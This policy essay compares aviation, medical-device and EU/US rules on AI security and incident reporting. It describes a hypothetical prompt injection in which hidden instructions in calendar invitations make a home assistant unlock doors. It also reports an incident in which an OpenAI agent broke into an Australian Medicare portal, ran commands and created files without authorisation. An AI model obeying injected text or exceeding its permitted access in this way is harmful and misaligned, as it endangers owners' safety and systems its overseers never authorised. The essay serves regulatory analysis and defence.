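Aviation rules make it slow to change approved software, but US medical-device law requires manufacturers to fix some flaws quickly. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To get such a device approved, the manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. The manufacturer must also make patches available on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

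The manufacturer must also list the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used Bluetooth library, the manufacturer can search its lists to see which of its pumps use that library. Buyers of Unitree's robots, who had no patch when researchers published a flaw in them, would have benefited from duties like these. The list can name an AI model and its version, but readers can't learn from it how the model behaves or whether its training data contained a backdoor.

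A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs a new review. For planned changes, the same 2022 law lets it instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the new version detects at least 95% of bleeds in a separate set of scans and does no worse on scans from the old brands. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise the old version stays in use. The company couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would change what the device is for.

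The test set needs to be large. If the software finds 190 of 200 bleeds, its measured detection rate is 95%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The company also shouldn't reuse one set of scans for every update, because it would gradually select versions that happen to do well on those scans.

A 5% miss rate would be far too high for a flight-control computer, but it can be acceptable for software that detects bleeding on scans, because a radiologist also reads the scan and the software catches some bleeds that people overlook. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, so it may allow an imperfect model if patients are better off with it.

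### Should AI meet the same bar?

One position is that AI in a critical role should meet the same standard as the software it replaces, because a fault in a model's weights can kill passengers just as a fault in ordinary code can. On this view, a developer's difficulty in producing evidence does not justify requiring less of it. Butler and Finelli made a similar complaint about ordinary software, warning that enthusiasm for computers' performance had crowded out serious safety concerns. The 2025 guidance for industrial plants comes close to this position by advising against letting language models make safety decisions.

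Critics argue that the bar would keep out systems that save lives. Pilots make mistakes too, and nobody requires them to prove a failure rate of one in a billion. A network that spots another aircraft 99% of the time could prevent collisions, even though that reliability would be too low for a flight-control computer. On this view, only narrow models such as ACAS Xu can satisfy the rules, and developers have an incentive to choose a system they can prove meets the requirements over one that works better.

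The second argument is right about DO-178C's methods, since line-by-line coverage is poor evidence about a neural network. It is less convincing against the principle that worse failures need stronger evidence, because that principle already allows imperfect systems. If the network only adds warnings to those of a proven system, and pilots can still cope when it is wrong, its failures may count as minor or major, and weaker evidence can be enough. But if pilots come to rely on the network, or the company removes the older system to save money, the same model's failures count as catastrophic, and a 99% detection rate isn't enough.

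### What developers of general-purpose models publish

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release each major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and test results. The cards typically cover how often the model complies with harmful requests, how well it resists prompt injection, and whether it could help someone build weapons or attack computers. This is far more than most software companies disclose, but it is quite different from the evidence an applicant for aircraft approval must provide.

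| | Aircraft software, level A | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Written requirements for each function | Almost any task, apart from forbidden uses |
| Dangers considered | Each way the system could fail on that aircraft | Selected dangers, mostly without a particular product in mind |
| Link from purpose to behaviour | Traced through code to tests | Estimated from samples of behaviour |
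| Who checks | A second person, with a regulator who can demand the records | Mainly the developer, with some outside testers |
| After a change | Analysis of what it affects, then repeated checks | New tests that the developer chooses |

Tests of AI agents also provide much weaker evidence than the aircraft standard requires. Suppose a developer reports no dangerous errors in 10,000 test tasks. By the same reasoning as for the flight software, the tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If an agent running equipment handled ten tasks an hour, that would allow up to 0.003 errors an hour, or one every two weeks. This is three million times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The true rate might be far lower, but the test can't show it. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use, which they won't if an attacker chooses the inputs.

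The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model's developer, who isn't seeking approval for the model to fly a plane. The company that builds the model into a cockpit or an infusion pump is responsible for supplying the missing evidence. That company usually has neither the training data nor the weights, and the developer may retire the version the company tested. An FDA-style change plan works only if the company controls when the model changes. To assure a regulator that the model in use is the one it tested, the company would need either a contract that fixes the version or a copy of the model to run itself.

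## Europe's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act: security duties and incident reports

A company that builds another developer's model into its product needs that developer to keep the model secure and report problems. Two European Union laws require parts of this. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to the harm it could do, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most devices and programs that can connect to a network.

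### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. These systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, such as attempts to extract memorised records. Prompt injection, such as an email that makes an assistant leak its user's files, fits the article's general wording, though the article doesn't name it. High-risk systems must also cope with errors that no attacker caused, for example by having a backup.

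Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security but sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider whose filter stops 90% of attacks can't tell from the law whether that is enough. Technical standards are meant to supply such details.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

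Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose effects could spread widely. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

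These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

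### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks and act on them from planning through to maintenance. They must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and must normally provide free security updates. Owners of Unitree's robots would have had a much stronger claim to a fix under these rules.

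The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars, aircraft and medical devices because they have their own rules. It also excludes some online services. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software that runs only remotely. A chatbot that people use only through a website is therefore probably excluded.

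Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without its owner's permission. A flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated and reported privately, wouldn't count.

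### An assistant that unlocks the door

Suppose a company in Dublin sells a smart-home speaker in Ireland, France and Germany. Its AI assistant can read the owner's calendar and unlock the front door. Burglars start sending owners calendar invitations with hidden instructions for the assistant to unlock the door. The first complaint reaches the company on the morning of Monday 7 December 2026, and by 3 p.m. its engineers have found one of the invitations in the logs.

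The reporting period starts when a prompt first assessment leaves the manufacturer reasonably certain, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the guidance by the consultancy Thomas Murray. In this case, that is 3 p.m. on Monday.

| Deadline | What the company must send |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 December, 3 p.m. (24 hours) | An early warning that someone is exploiting a flaw, and the countries where it knows the speaker is on sale |
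| Thursday 10 December, 3 p.m. (72 hours) | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, what the company has done, and what owners can do |
| 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | The severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything known about the attackers |

The company files each report once, through an online platform that ENISA runs. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the report goes to the national response team in the country where the company has its main establishment, here Ireland, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The Irish team then passes it to the French and German teams. The company must also inform affected owners. If it is slow to do so, the national teams can inform them instead.

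In December 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to report the flaw but not yet to repair it, although consumer law may require a repair. The Act's repair duty will not cover speakers sold before December 2027 unless the company substantially modifies them after that date. From then on, new smart-home assistants will also face stricter checks before sale than most products, because the Act lists them as "important".

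The AI Act adds little here. A household assistant generally isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 wouldn't apply. If the speaker uses another company's model and that model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires that company to secure it. The company would have to report the burglaries only if the harm they caused met the Act's definition of a serious incident and the company could link them to its model.

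### Is a model's behaviour a "vulnerability"?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Being open to prompt injection is a susceptibility in the ordinary sense, so the speaker company would probably fail if it argued that its software worked as designed because the assistant read the calendar and followed what it treated as a request.

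From December 2027, the Act also bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under the broad reading, a language model's general tendency to follow instructions in text would count as one, and no company could legally sell an assistant that reads strangers' messages, because nobody knows how to remove that tendency. A more workable reading would treat the specific route of attack as the vulnerability, which here is the assistant's ability to unlock a door without asking the owner after it reads an invitation. The company can fix that by adding a confirmation step in ordinary code.

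Even then, it is unclear what the company must report. If the burglars reword their invitations to get past a new filter, that might be a second vulnerability or only another attack on the first. A jailbreak by the speaker's own user probably wouldn't count as active exploitation, since the system's owner gave permission. It is also unclear how responsible the company is for a model it rents. The Act covers remote computing that a product needs to function, but only if the manufacturer designed the software or took responsibility for its design.

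The separate duty to report severe incidents may avoid some of these questions, because it doesn't depend on finding a vulnerability. An incident is severe if, for example, it harms the product's ability to protect important functions, and locking a front door is surely an important function. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which implies that incidents without an attacker can also be reportable.

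### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 US time, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed.

The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that the Medicare portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

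OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during the review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September it reported the break-in to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

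The data was mostly harmless, so the delay mattered mainly because the flaw was still there. For at least four weeks, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about and that a criminal could have found.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had informed the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to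 Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### Would European law have required a warning?

If the portal had belonged to a French agency, OpenAI probably still wouldn't have had a clear legal duty to warn it. The incident doesn't seem serious enough to fall under Article 55, since nobody was hurt and nothing important stopped working. The agent also used an unreleased model, and the AI Act mainly governs models on the EU market. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which might have included this one, but those reports go to the AI Office rather than the affected agency.

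The Cyber Resilience Act places its reporting duty on the manufacturer of the flawed product. OpenAI hadn't made the portal, and a website an agency builds for its own use isn't a product on the market. OpenAI could still have reported voluntarily. For a commercial product, the manufacturer would have to decide whether an AI agent that broke in without being told to counts as a "malicious actor".

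Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, requires many public bodies to report significant incidents on their own systems. It wouldn't have helped in the Medicare case either, because the agency that owned the system didn't know about the break-in, and the company that knew had no duty to tell the agency.

A rule to fill this gap would have to apply to the agent's developer, require notice to the system's owner, and not depend on proof of serious harm. If OpenAI had needed to give notice within 24 hours, Services Australia would have heard by 13 August. But such a rule wouldn't have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and it could discourage companies from looking for break-ins. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar weakness. As Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes, it doesn't require manufacturers to search their older products for exploited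 flaws. A deadline therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run. OpenAI told the hearing that it now monitors its agents this way.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. Australia will need to set the reporting threshold carefully. On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister described the breach as "low impact" and identified no regulatory implications, yet within a week the prime minister had announced a taskforce to review it.

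### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

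States have gone further, and members of Congress have proposed federal rules. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a Republican bill from June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft bill, which would give outside evaluators a deadline too.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline |
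|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | US Commerce Department | 7 days |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | US Commerce Department | 72 hours, for imminent dangers that outside evaluators find |

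California's deadlines probably wouldn't have applied to the Medicare break-in. The state's law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if the loss of control causes death or injury. Its other criteria are mainly catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer. A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell fits the break-in better because it would have developers promptly report any material loss of control over autonomous agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

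The main US federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set one national standard for incident reports and audits. Its sponsors want to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November one of its Democratic co-sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to require more incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) also describe a new cross-party group in the House of Representatives that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress.

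Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but a Republican president can veto their bills. In the meantime, much depends on cooperation. At a Washington conference on 1 December, where OpenAI and other companies were represented, experts urged AI developers and infrastructure providers to work together more closely (Keith, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*).

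### How aviation investigates accidents

Under all these rules, the company describes its own incident. After a plane crash, an independent body investigates. International rules require the country where the crash happened to open the investigation, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. In the US, the operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. It must also report certain failures, such as a flight-control malfunction, even if nobody is hurt. By that standard, a company would have to report that its AI agent broke into a government server, whatever data the agent read.

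The board publishes its report, and lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for airline staff to be frank. OpenAI asked METR for an outside account of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could choose the investigator and the terms. California is now suing OpenAI, so the company's lawyers have good reason to check what it writes about later incidents.

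An AI board couldn't investigate every incident, so it would have to select the most serious or instructive. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. In aviation, pilots and others report many smaller events confidentially to a system run by NASA, the US space agency. A bill in Congress, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would similarly support voluntary reports of AI flaws.

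### Cost, overlap and early disclosure

Searching for incidents can cost far more than reporting them. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that its review of about 50 petabytes of data was costing more than $500,000 a day. A small speaker company couldn't afford a similar review. The Cyber Resilience Act does exempt small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed changes that make routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate work.

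The complaint about overlapping duties is fair. If the burglars' invitations also exposed owners' calendars, the Dublin company might have to send a second report to the data protection authority within 72 hours, under the EU's privacy law. However, a high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, provided the manufacturer's declaration shows the required level of protection. This avoids duplicate security assessments, but the incident reports remain separate.

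The objection about early disclosure is harder to answer, because a report on an unrepaired flaw can help attackers if it leaks, and a platform that collects such reports is an attractive target. The early warning reduces this danger by requiring very little technical detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) also lets the national team that first receives a report delay sharing it with other countries in limited cases, such as when a fix should arrive within 72 hours or the report contains enough information for an unskilled attacker to exploit the flaw.

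Prompt injections will often meet that last condition. An attacker who reads about a flaw in conventional software may need weeks to write a program that exploits it, but the sentence "the assistant obeys calendar invitations" describes most of the burglars' method. The delay must end, however, once an effective protective measure is available, and advice to users can count as one. If the Dublin company tells its customers on the first day to disconnect the assistant from the lock, the Irish team can no longer use this exception to withhold the details from its French and German colleagues.
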